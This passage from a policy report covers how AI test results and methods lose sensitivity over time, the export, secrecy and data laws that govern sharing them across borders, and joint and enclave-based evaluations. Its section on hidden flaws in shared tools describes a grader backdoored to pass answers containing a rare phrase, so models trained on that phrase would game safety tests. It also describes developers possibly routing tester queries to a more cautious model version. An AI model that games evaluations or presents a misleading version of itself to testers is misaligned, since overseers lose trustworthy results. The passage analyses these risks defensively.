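Converting scores into months adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI's average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to make that improvement, twice the average lag. The likely range for a single model's score can also be wider than the 8-point gap. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a 10.9-point range from 148.4 to 159.3.

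A developer can also raise its scores without learning its competitor's method, by distilling the competitor's model, training on material that resembles the test, or spending more on computing. It may then match the competitor's scores in four months and still not know the method after a year. Conversely, if a developer understands a method but has too few chips to use it, its scores lag behind its knowledge, and withholding the method from it achieves nothing.

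American companies publish some open-weight models and Chinese companies keep some of theirs closed, so a comparison of open and closed models is not a comparison of rival and domestic developers. A government may also have access to models that no one outside it has tested. Release dates are misleading too, because developers hold back finished models for different lengths of time. Suppose a closed developer holds its model back for three months and a rival holds its own back for one. If the rival releases its model four months after the closed developer does, it finished that model six months after the closed developer finished its own.

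A lag of four to seven months is therefore a starting point that a specialist in the method should adjust. The specialist can look for similar published work and check whether the rival's recent models behave as though they use the method. The lag will probably be shorter for a simple idea that many people could have, and longer for a method that took hundreds of expensive experiments to find.

### What does not expire on this schedule

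Some information loses its sensitivity only when a particular event happens, however long that takes.

| Information | What ends its sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Details of an unpatched flaw | Repairs on most of the affected systems |
| Knowledge that helps to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Usually nothing |
| Details of power grids, telephone networks and similar systems | Replacement of the equipment, perhaps after decades |
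| Elicitation methods that work on many models | Wide publication, or models that no longer need them |

An old report about a flaw can still be sensitive if the flaw has not been fixed. If a hospital has never installed the repair, a description from three years ago is as useful to an attacker as a new one. Infrastructure changes even more slowly. A transformer station can stay in service for 40 years, so a risk study that names the most vulnerable stations may remain sensitive for decades.

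Catch-up times between leading developers don't show how long weapons knowledge stays sensitive, because the main danger if it leaks may come from groups that aren't competing with them. A rival state may have known for decades how to make a certain nerve agent, so sharing the details would give it nothing, but a criminal group has no research programme that would let it catch up in four months.

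How quickly an elicitation method becomes outdated depends on how general it is. A prompt that exploits one model's quirks becomes useless when the developer retires that model. A general technique, such as having one copy of a model check another's plans, may still work on later models.

A technique can become more sensitive with time as models improve. Suppose one doubles a model's success rate at a dangerous task. On a weak model, the rate rises from 1 to 2 per cent, and a reviewer may reasonably see no harm in publishing the technique. On a later model, the same technique raises the rate from 30 to 60 per cent, a gain of 30 percentage points instead of one.

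Old records may also become more valuable when someone finds a new use for them. A set of transcripts that was too large for analysts to read in 2024 may be easy for a model to search in 2026. A harmless fault can become serious when someone discovers another fault that gives access to it. A friendly institute that receives the records may later lose its best security staff or come under a hostile government. The sender can't take back what it has shared, so before sharing a document that will stay sensitive for decades, it should consider how the recipient might change as well as its present condition.

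### Deployment as a step change

Most leads over competitors shrink gradually, but a model's release changes the sensitivity of several items in one day. Before release, only the developer and a few testers know what the model can do, whereas afterwards any competitor with an account can measure it. This is why Thurnherr treats the same test result differently before and after release.

Release lowers sensitivity less for results that customers can't reproduce. If an institute tested a version without safeguards, the public version will refuse many of the same tasks, and the institute's figures will remain the only evidence of what the underlying model can do. Release also reveals little about how the developer trained the model, so its training methods lose sensitivity more slowly, as other developers catch up. The model's weights stay secret unless the developer publishes them.

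Releasing a model makes information about weaknesses in its safeguards more sensitive. A prompt that defeats an unreleased model's restrictions is of little use to a criminal who has no access to the model, but from the day of release anyone with an account can use it. Testers should therefore treat such prompts like any other unrepaired flaw, even as they prepare to share their test scores more widely.

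A limited release may reduce the sensitivity of a model's test results only slightly. If a developer sells a model to 50 selected companies, most competitors still can't test it, so its results should stay close to the tier for unreleased models. If the developer cancels the release, the expected date for sharing never arrives, and the institute needs another trigger for its review, such as the release of a comparable model by someone else.

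Thurnherr warns that sharing detailed results without the developer's agreement could damage relations even after release, although the risk is lower then. An institute can reduce this risk by agreeing on a timetable with the developer before the test. Under it, the institute might give one secure ally the general conclusion before release, give the network the rounded result on release day, and consider sharing the repeatable method some months later.

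### GPT-2's staged release

In 2019, OpenAI tried releasing a model in stages. In February it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue text much more convincingly than earlier models. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published a paper and released a small version with 124 million parameters, but withheld the full model's weights, training data and training code.

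OpenAI released larger versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August. Between releases, it watched for misuse and gave outside researchers access to larger versions to study the risks. It released the full model in November, nearly nine months after the announcement, and said it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

In August 2019, before OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, two Brown University graduates published their own model of the same size, which they had built by following the published description. They estimated that someone could repeat the work for about $50,000 in cloud computing. OpenAI had withheld the weights, but its paper and the research it built on described the method almost fully enough to repeat. Withholding the weights delayed replication by about six months. That delay is within the range of recent estimates for open-weight models,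 but one case from a time when the field was much smaller is weak support for those estimates.

Critics at the time accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract attention, and the lack of serious misuse seems to support them. Defenders of the delay can answer that it gave researchers time to study machine-written text and build tools to detect it. The record can't settle the dispute, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February.

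Releasing the model in stages did give OpenAI a chance to stop. If people had misused the 355-million-parameter version on a large scale, OpenAI could have withheld the larger versions. This works only when the earlier versions resemble the later ones, since releasing a small model that can't carry out an attack gives little warning that a larger one can.

### Detail against age

The grid combines the five levels of detail with three ages of information. In each cell, the first entry is for a network of friendly institutes and the second is for a rival government. The grid applies to findings about a model whose main danger is that a competitor would gain time or learn what the model can do.

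| Level | Model not yet released | Released, but rivals have not caught up | Released, and rivals have caught up |
|---|---|---|---|
| General conclusion | Case by case; withhold | Share; share | Share; share |
| Rounded result | Withhold; withhold | Share; case by case | Share; share |
| Outline of method | Withhold; withhold | Share; case by case | Share; share |
| Repeatable method | Withhold; withhold | Case by case; withhold | Share; case by case |
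| Working files | Withhold; withhold | Withhold; withhold | Case by case; withhold |

A single close ally may receive more information than the network, particularly in the first column, where an early warning is most useful. An official can also separate a method from its findings. Before the model's release, a test outline that names no model and gives no result may be harmless to share, even though the full report has to wait.

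Working files stay restricted in the last column because rivals' progress removes only one reason to protect them. The files may still contain test questions that a leak would spoil, or enough transcripts to help train another model. The institute can release them once someone has checked for both.

Information that stays sensitive even after rivals catch up should never move to the last column just because it is old. Five months after the model's release, for example, rival developers may have found a method as good as the one in the invented test of hacking ability, but criminals probably have not. The test's repeatable method therefore stays in the middle column, and the institute decides case by case whether another friendly partner needs it.

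## Legal controls and official markings

Officials can use the grid only for information they are legally free to share. Export controls, secrecy laws, confidentiality duties and contracts can each forbid an exchange that looks sensible on technical grounds. Breaking some of them is a crime, even if the exchange would benefit safety research. Several changed in 2025 and 2026, so officials need to know the date of any guidance they rely on.

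### American export controls

The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. They cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (August 2026 text) includes everything in the United States and everything of American origin, wherever it is, except for listed exemptions. If a British institute receives a covered method from an American one and passes it to a third country, American rules can still apply to the second transfer.

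An item covered by US export regulations does not necessarily need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a Commerce Control List of sensitive items. Covered items that are not on the list are labelled EAR99, and usually need a licence only if they are going to an embargoed country or a blacklisted recipient, or are for a prohibited use such as building nuclear weapons. Most AI safety research that falls under the regulations is probably EAR99. The exceptions tend to depend on what is being tested. For example, the list includes technology for developing "intrusion software", though it exempts vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response.

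An export can happen without anything leaving the country. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, which is called a "deemed export". SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from an American national laboratory, lists as examples reading a specification, having a conversation and hands-on training. Permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees, do not count as foreign for this purpose.

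A guest's nationality can be hard to establish. If a researcher gives up Chinese citizenship to become British, the regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, treats telling her something as an export to Britain, her most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The State Department's separate rules for military items treat it as an export to every country whose citizenship she has ever held, including China, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. BIS's introductory page, *Deemed Exports*, refers loosely to a person's "country or countries of nationality", but the regulation is binding.

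#### The exemption for published research

Most academic research is exempt from these controls on one of two grounds. The first is that the information is published, which includes anything on a public website or presented without restriction at a conference open to the interested public. A manuscript sent to foreign co-authors, reviewers or the organisers of an open conference also counts as published information if the writer intends to publish it.

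The second exemption covers the results of fundamental research. This is research whose results people in the field ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. The researchers must intend to publish and be free to, but they need not have published yet. The research keeps the exemption if a sponsor checks that a paper does not reveal secrets the sponsor supplied, or if a federal agency reviews its own scientists' work before publication.

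Deciding to keep a result secret can end the exemption. BIS states that once a researcher, institution or company chooses to restrict results, those results become subject to the regulations if they are otherwise in scope. A developer that withholds a dangerous method on safety grounds and then wants to share it confidentially with one foreign institute therefore faces an export check that it could have avoided by posting the method online. There is a reason for the rule, since nobody can control what is already public, but it makes careful sharing harder than careless publication.

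The regulations also exempt non-proprietary system descriptions, as well as information for certain work on standards. Both exemptions help with exchanges that carry little technical risk anyway, such as a general outline of a test or a joint definition of an incident.

#### The control on model weights and what became of it

In January 2025 the United States adopted an export control specifically for model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) applied it to certain advanced models whose weights were not public. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the control excluded any such model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ computational operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 1.05 trillion parameters would reach that limit after about 16 trillion tokens. Because the limit was based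 on training computation, a model below it would not have come under the control even if a test showed that the model was dangerous.

The AI diffusion framework did not require compliance until 15 May 2025, and two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the framework. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditor, found a year later that the framework was legally still in effect. It also held that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress.

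The control ended on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new rule rescinded most of the framework, including the list entry for model weights, 4E091. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also removed a related provision on foreign-made weights. Guidance written between January 2025 and November 2026 may therefore describe a licence requirement that no longer exists.

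Even with the entry removed, the general regulations probably apply to unpublished weights in the United States, most likely with the label EAR99. Sending these weights to a blacklisted recipient or for a prohibited use could still require a licence. Published weights fall outside the regulations.

The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if the exporter knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of BIS's performance measure, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A joint safety experiment on a few dozen rented chips would be far below the limit. But BIS adds together the computing power that all such companies receive from a data centre and any centres linked to it, so the experiment could still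 put a centre over the limit if it is already close.

BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it is unclear whether BIS can change this without a new law. The rule is in force, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise it.

### Classified and controlled information in the United States

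Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, American officials can classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret if they can identify or describe the damage its disclosure could do to national security. The government must also own, control or have produced the information, so a company's own test result is not classified merely because it is alarming. If government testers reproduce the result and compare it with intelligence about a rival, their report may well be classified.

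The order bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear connection with national security. It also recognizes the aggregation effect by letting officials classify a collection of unclassified items if the combination reveals something the individual items do not.

The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment it comes into existence, even if a private company produced it. A developer should involve the government before testing what its model knows about warheads, because the test could produce transcripts that the developer may not lawfully keep on its own computers, let alone send abroad.

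Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, ranks below classified information. It is information held by the government, or by someone on its behalf, that a law, regulation or government-wide policy protects. Examples include companies' trade secrets and technical data under export control. The marking can also restrict which foreigners may see a document. NOFORN means none may, and REL TO is followed by a list of permitted countries. A report by CAISI, the American testing centre, could easily be CUI because it contains a developer's proprietary data. A federal employee who discloses trade secrets without authority commits a crime, so a friendly relationship with the foreign institute is not enough to justify sharing them.

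### China

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers secrets in science and technology. It sets three levels of secrecy, which normally last at most 30, 20 and 10 years. More detailed rules from 2015 also cover scientific matters whose disclosure would reduce the country's technological competitiveness, a broader test than damage to security. The rules exclude matters that are already public.

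The 2024 revision also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but would still do harm if leaked. Many Chinese universities and laboratories are state bodies. A researcher from one of them may be unable to discuss something that the other participants consider routine, or to explain why. Sending the questions weeks in advance gives the researcher time to get permission.

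China regulates exports of data separately. The Cyberspace Administration of China reviews transfers of "important data", which are data whose misuse could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. It also reviews large transfers of personal data. Since 2024 the general threshold has been one million people in a year, or 10,000 if the data are sensitive. Rules issued in March 2024 exempt data from academic cooperation if they contain neither personal nor important data. Under the same rules, an organisation need not treat its data as important for this purpose unless the authorities have told it that they are or published a notice saying so. Researchers could normally export a table of test scores without review, but a collection of real conversations between users and a Chinese chatbot might require it.

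China's commerce ministry also keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or needs a permit. In 2020 it added AI-based interactive interfaces and personalised recommendations based on data analysis. Entries like these name kinds of product, so it is hard to tell whether they cover methods for testing those products. China has since revised the catalogue, and the Chinese partner should check the current version. A separate Export Control Law covers dual-use and military items. Like the American regulations, it can apply when a Chinese citizen or organisation gives a controlled item to a foreigner without sending it abroad.

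### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Since August 2025, Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act has required the European Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to keep confidential any information they obtain in doing so, including trade secrets and source code. They may request only data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The duty of confidentiality also covers information that developers of general-purpose models submit to the AI Office.

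The Commission and member states may, where necessary, share confidential information with "regulatory authorities" in other countries if a confidentiality arrangement between them gives adequate protection. This wording could exclude many AI safety institutes because they are not regulators. However, the article also preserves authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. An AI Office official who wants to alert the British institute to a danger would do better to send a short warning under that provision than to forward the developer's file.

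Whether British export law requires a licence depends mainly on where the technology goes. Emailing a listed technology abroad, or describing it by telephone to someone abroad, can require one. Explaining it to a foreign visitor in Britain generally does not, unless the speaker knows that the information is for weapons of mass destruction overseas. Britain also exempts basic scientific research and information in the public domain.

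British research-security guidance covers some of what the export lists omit. *Trusted Research*, from the government's National Protective Security Authority, advises academics to check a partner's ownership, military links and legal obligations at home. Universities can take doubtful cases to the government's Research Collaboration Advice Team. The guidance is not legally binding, but a funder can make following it a condition of a grant. The National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to disclose a trade secret without authority in order to benefit a foreign power.

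### Contracts and developers' own promises

Contracts often govern test results that no law covers. In August 2024 the American institute, now CAISI, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements, so it needed a way to discuss the companies' models with a foreign government.

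A contract can make an agreed timetable for sharing results binding and name the foreign institutes it covers. It should also provide for emergencies, so that lawyers don't have to negotiate disclosure while the danger grows. For example, a clause might allow the institute to tell two named governments its general conclusion within 24 hours of finding a danger to life, provided it informs the developer at the same time.

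A contract cannot override public records law. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so people can request its documents under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. The Act has exemptions for information received in confidence, commercial interests and national security, but the institute cannot guarantee that a tribunal will agree that one applies. Developers should know this before they share information with the institute.

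Developers also make promises in their safety frameworks, the published policies on how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The scores measure what companies have written, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises.

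For an official who hopes to receive information, the main problem is how the frameworks are worded. Stelling and colleagues found that most use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important actions. In Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, which is typical, the company aims to inform appropriate government authorities if a model reaches a critical level of capability and poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. The company judges the risk and chooses which government to inform.

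Laws now give the frameworks some force. Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice must supply their frameworks to the AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Neither requirement entitles a foreign institute to test results. Developers have also weakened some commitments between versions without explanation, so an official who relies on a commitment should keep a dated copy of the framework.

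### The Traffic Light Protocol

Computer security teams mark documents with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) to show how widely recipients may share them. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, maintains the protocol. Version 2.0, from 2022, has four labels, one of which has a stricter variant.

| Marking | Who may receive it | Possible use in AI safety |
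|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it or were in the meeting | A prompt that defeats a safeguard still in use |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Test results for an unreleased model |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it to protect themselves | Advice to switch off a vulnerable feature |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not public channels | Lessons from a repaired flaw |
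| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A published definition of an incident |

A recipient who wants to share more widely has to ask the source. The difference between the two AMBER markings is easy to miss and can be serious. Some testing organisations have AI developers as clients, so one that received a competitor's results under plain AMBER might think it could pass them on to those clients. "Community" under GREEN needs a definition, because it could mean the 10 or so institutes in a network or everyone who works on AI security.

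TLP markings depend on trust. They do not require encryption, limit what a recipient does with the information, or override a court order or a request for public records. A TLP:CLEAR label does not grant an export licence. If a document is also classified or CUI, the official marking takes precedence.

### What the rules leave out

Most of these rules sort information by subject, item or recipient. The table applies them to a score from a private test and an unpublished safety method, neither of which concerns weapons. The entries are inferences from the rules' wording.

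| Rule | What decides the outcome | Test score | Safety method |
|---|---|---|---|
| American export controls | Item, destination, recipient and use | Often not "technology" at all | Usually unlisted; some recipients need a licence |
| American classification | Government control and damage to security | Only if the government produced or controls it | The same |
| Chinese state secrets | An official decision about harm | Possible | Possible, on grounds of competitiveness |
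| Chinese data rules | Personal or important data | Usually free | Usually free |
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Whether an authority obtained it under the Act | Protected | Protected |
| British export controls | Item, destination and use | Usually unlisted | Usually unlisted |

No rule in the table depends on how much a method improves a model or how close a finding is to a red line. As a result, export law can block a harmless exchange, such as sending an unpublished anomaly detector to a blacklisted university, and permit a risky one, such as describing a powerful elicitation method to a company that is not blacklisted.

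Officials have less published guidance on this than researchers do. Bucknall and colleagues found detailed public guidelines for academics and companies, but say that governments are opaque about how they manage the risks of cooperating with rivals. They add that safeguards that once seemed sufficient may not be after a technology becomes sensitive.

### One method under two legal systems

Suppose a researcher has found but not published a sequence of planning instructions that doubles a model's success rate at long programming tasks. She is invited to explain it at a closed workshop in Boston, where the audience includes a Chinese citizen from a Chinese university.

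If a researcher works for an American company, the first question is whether the method she discusses falls under the export regulations. A passing remark that planning helps probably does not, but the full instructions could well count as technology. Presenting them at a closed workshop does not count as publishing them. She may still explain them if they came from fundamental research and she is free to publish them and intends to. If her company has decided to keep them as a trade secret, the fundamental research exemption does not apply, and her talk is an export to China.

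It would probably still not need a licence, because no entry on the control list obviously covers a way of prompting a model to write software. It might need one if the listener's university is on BIS's blacklist, or if the instructions are for producing intrusion software. She can ask BIS for an advisory opinion if she is unsure. She also needs her employer's permission, which may be harder to get than the government's.

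Now suppose she works at a Chinese state laboratory and brings the same method to Boston. She first checks whether the laboratory has designated the method a state secret or a work secret. The laboratory has grounds to consider doing so, since a method that doubles a model's success rate affects competitiveness. If the laboratory has designated it as either, she can't give the talk without approval.

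If it has not, she must check the technology catalogue. The instructions might count as part of an interactive AI interface. It is also unclear whether a workshop talk is an export under the catalogue's rules, which cover transfers through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation. Her laboratory should ask the commerce authorities. The data rules are unlikely to matter if her slides contain no personal or important data.

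In both systems, her employer's decision to keep the method secret restricts her more than any rule about AI. If neither employer objects, she could probably give the talk lawfully in either case, even though an unpublished elicitation method should be withheld from a rival by default. Whoever clears the talk should set limits for her answers as well as her slides, because American law treats spoken answers as exports, just as it does files.

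## Ways to cooperate without handing over the sensitive data

Two countries can often work on a safety problem together without sharing their most sensitive material. They can test a public model, share a finding without the files behind it, or let a partner query a model without giving it a copy. The table lists seven such arrangements, starting with the least technical. Partners can combine them, and should use the later ones only when the simpler ones would not answer their question.

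| Arrangement | What still leaks | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Public models and harmless test subjects | What each side is good at testing | The partners are new to each other, or mainly want to improve their methods |
| Shared protocols and definitions | Details in the examples; the drafters' priorities | Results from different countries have to be comparable |
| Shared test software | How the partners run tests; full transcripts, if they exchange logs carelessly | Each side has private test items and wants to run them in the same way |
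| Redacted or delayed reports | Whatever readers can infer from the rest | The partner needs a finding but not the means to repeat it |
| Query access without the weights | The questions, to the developer; the answers, to the tester | The partner has to see how a non-public model behaves |
| Secure environments | The agreed results, and anything that escapes through a flaw | The model and the test are both secret |
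| Verification | The answer to the agreed question | The partner needs to confirm one claim |

### Joint tests on public models

The international network of AI institutes has relied mostly on the first three arrangements. It changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's ten members as of July 2026: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

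Members have published three joint tests. The first, in November 2024, was the pilot that used British and Singaporean software. The second covered safeguards in different languages, and the third covered AI agents, which are systems that plan and use tools to complete a task.

| Test | Models | Who did what | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in ten languages (February 2025) | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both open-weight | Singapore led and ran the models; institutes from the other members except the United States helped to translate prompts and judge answers | Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English |
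| Agents: data leaks and fraud (results July 2025) | One open-weight and one closed; names withheld | Singapore led; France and Kenya added tasks; several countries translated tasks and judged results | The agents acted safely in about 46 per cent of tasks with one model and 23 per cent with the other |
| Agents: hacking (results July 2025) | Two open models; names withheld | Britain led and ran tests with Australia and the EU; Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis | Doubling the limit on tokens produced almost no extra successes |

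Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe the language test in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The institutes took 699 English prompts from public datasets and translated all or some of them into each of nine other languages. Singapore ran the prompts on the two models, a third model judged the answers, and people at the institutes checked its judgements. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English ones. In some languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models sometimes warned that a request was harmful but then gave part of the harmful instructions.

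Nobody had to share secrets for this work, since anyone could download the models and the institutes published the prompts online. The members contributed people who knew, for instance, that refusals in Japanese or Farsi tend to be indirect because a flat "no" would be rude. However, developers may now train future models on the published prompts.

Another drawback is that lessons from public models may not hold for stronger ones. In the hacking test, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt hardly helped. AISI later found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. An institute that had used the joint test's token limit would have underestimated the newer model. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* had warned of this danger.

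A country can help its partners by publishing a tool, even if it doesn't join their tests. The United States took part in neither of the later tests but still contributed to one. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hacking test used CAISI's published version of Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles.

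Taking part in a joint test does not guarantee much influence, either. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classes the language test as "extractive collaboration". Kenya's team judged the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. Kenya did write ten of the fraud tasks in the agents test. Since the models and prompts from the language test are public, a Kenyan team with enough computing power could now repeat it without asking anyone, which would be impossible with a secret model.

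### Protocols and software

The agents test shows why partners need common definitions. Some agents began a malicious task and then stopped to ask for clarification. Human judges counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but the judging models sometimes counted it as a pass. Overall, the two models' verdicts differed from the human ones on about 23 and 28 per cent of tasks. Two governments with different rules on such points could publish very different safety scores for the same model.

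Writing a common rule solves this and reveals nothing about anyone's models, as long as its examples do not come from a secret test. Drafting it can take a long time, though, and a country that joins late may have to accept rules that suit someone else's tests.

Shared software ensures that partners follow the rules in the same way. Britain's *Inspect* sends tasks to a model, runs its tools, records what happens and calculates the score. Each institute can install its own copy and add tasks without ever showing them to the others. In the hacking test, three institutes first ran the same tasks with the same settings. Each then changed different settings, such as the prompts or the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. This divided the work while keeping the results comparable.

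The software's logs can contain full transcripts, so partners should agree beforehand which parts to exchange. In the hacking test, the transcripts showed that the models had run into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. An institute that saw only the scores would have blamed the models for these failures. When the tasks are sensitive, the institute that ran them can look for such faults itself and send only a count.

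### Hidden flaws in shared tools

A partner could plant a flaw in a tool that both sides build. For example, a grading program might mark any answer containing a certain rare phrase as safe. The country that planted the rule could train its models to use the phrase, and they would pass every joint test. Another flaw might copy the other side's private test items to an outside computer. The program would otherwise work normally, so neither flaw would show up in everyday use.

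Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools openly and rewarding people who find flaws in them. This approach also suits test software, which seldom needs to be secret even when the tasks do.

The history of encryption suggests that openness helps only if someone acts on what reviewers find. In the mid-2000s, a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG became part of American and international standards. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers showed publicly that whoever had chosen its constants could hold a hidden key that would let them predict its output. The generator stayed in the American standard until 2014, after leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency was behind the flaw. A joint project therefore needs someone with the authority to withdraw a tool while a reported flaw is still under investigation.

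Reading the code also doesn't help if the program people install differs from the code they read. Developers can deal with this by using "reproducible builds", which let anyone who builds the program from the published code get exactly the same file. If the official file contains something extra, one honest person who builds it independently can show the mismatch.

Each side should still take ordinary precautions, such as running the shared tool on a computer with no internet connection, giving the tool only the files it needs, and repeating a sample of tests with different software. These steps take little effort and work even if the reviewers miss something.

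### Redacted and delayed reports

An institute can share a report after redacting the parts that could do harm. Canada's institute recommends in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators give readers enough information to understand and trust a result. According to UK AISI's summary, the Canadian institute also advises them to withhold datasets on hacking or weapons of mass destruction, and insights into how to jailbreak models.

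Removing a system's name doesn't always hide its identity. The report on the agents test calls one system "Model B" but describes it as smaller and open-weight, and says its developer officially supports three of the nine languages tested: English, French and Hindi. A reader who compares these details with developers' published documentation can shorten the list of candidates considerably. This is unlikely to harm anyone here, but the same three facts could identify an unreleased model. Before sharing a redacted report, an institute should ask a colleague who doesn't know the missing facts to try to work them out.

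Redaction also makes mistakes harder to correct. According to the full report on the hacking test, Model E did worse as the temperature rose and Model F was unaffected. The summary on AISI's website reverses the two models. Outsiders can't rerun the test to find out which version is right, because they don't know which models the letters stand for. An institute that hides the names should therefore let at least one trusted partner see them and check the report.

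Delaying publication works only for information that soon stops being sensitive, and the delay itself can reveal something. If an institute normally publishes within a month, a three-month wait may suggest that it found something. Setting a fixed publication date for all reports of the same kind avoids this.

### Query access without the weights

Under structured access, a partner can use a model for agreed purposes while the developer keeps the weights. In the simplest form, the partner sends questions over the internet and receives answers. The developer can also provide a version with some safeguards removed, share the probabilities the model assigns to each word, or let the partner retrain a copy that stays on the developer's computers. Each addition lets the partner learn more but also gives a dishonest partner more to misuse.

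Governments already work with developers on non-public systems. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI under which the institute's specialists look for weaknesses in the companies' safeguards. In an early cross-border case, the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and reported the test in December 2024. Bucknall and colleagues contrast this kind of joint work with coordination, in which countries announce a common goal and pursue it separately.

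The developer can read the tester's questions, unless the parties arrange otherwise. A list of questions about one power-grid controller could reveal to the developer, or anyone who breaks into its logs, which piece of equipment worries the institute. Developers can promise not to keep the questions, but the tester has to take their word for it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly.

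The tester also can't tell which model is answering. A developer could route the institute's queries to a more cautious version than the one it sells. This may be unlikely with a company in an allied country, and a contract can cover it. It matters much more if a developer in a rival country offers query access as proof that its model is safe.

Some research, such as searching a model's internal workings for signs of deception, needs more than questions and answers. A developer can run the researcher's code on its own machines and return the measurements, but this lets the developer see the code. If both the model and the code must stay secret, the work has to run in a computing environment that neither side can inspect.

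### A secure-evaluation trial, step by step

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when it stops. The chip can also sign a hash of the software that is running. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes even slightly, so an outsider can check that the enclave is running the agreed software.

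*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this method with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a Google model whose weights are secret. Google announced the trial in August 2026. Two organisations brought private test prompts. AVERI, a research institute for outside evaluation of AI, used prompts from the benchmark group MLCommons that no model had ever processed. These prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts for drawing out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

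The procedure has seven steps.

1. The developer and the tester agree to work together. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model, and the tester prepares the prompts and any code for analysing the answers.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives that party the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed fingerprint and compares it with the one it expects.
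4. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, each can supply a fake model or fake test for the other to practise on.
5. Each side sends its code and secret files to the enclave.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts of its own, as long as a program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
7. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should have them. It then shuts down.

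The trial ran on one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, in Google's cloud. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the testers could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts or the answers. Trask and colleagues report no safety scores for Gemini, so the trial should be judged on whether the procedure worked.

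#### How blind was it?

It worked with some important exceptions, which Trask and colleagues disclose. In step 6, the tester should be able to confirm that the developer's code can't send the prompts anywhere. But Google's code for running Gemini included proprietary parts that would have taken too long to replace, so outsiders couldn't check all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, because Google's build process uses private signing keys.

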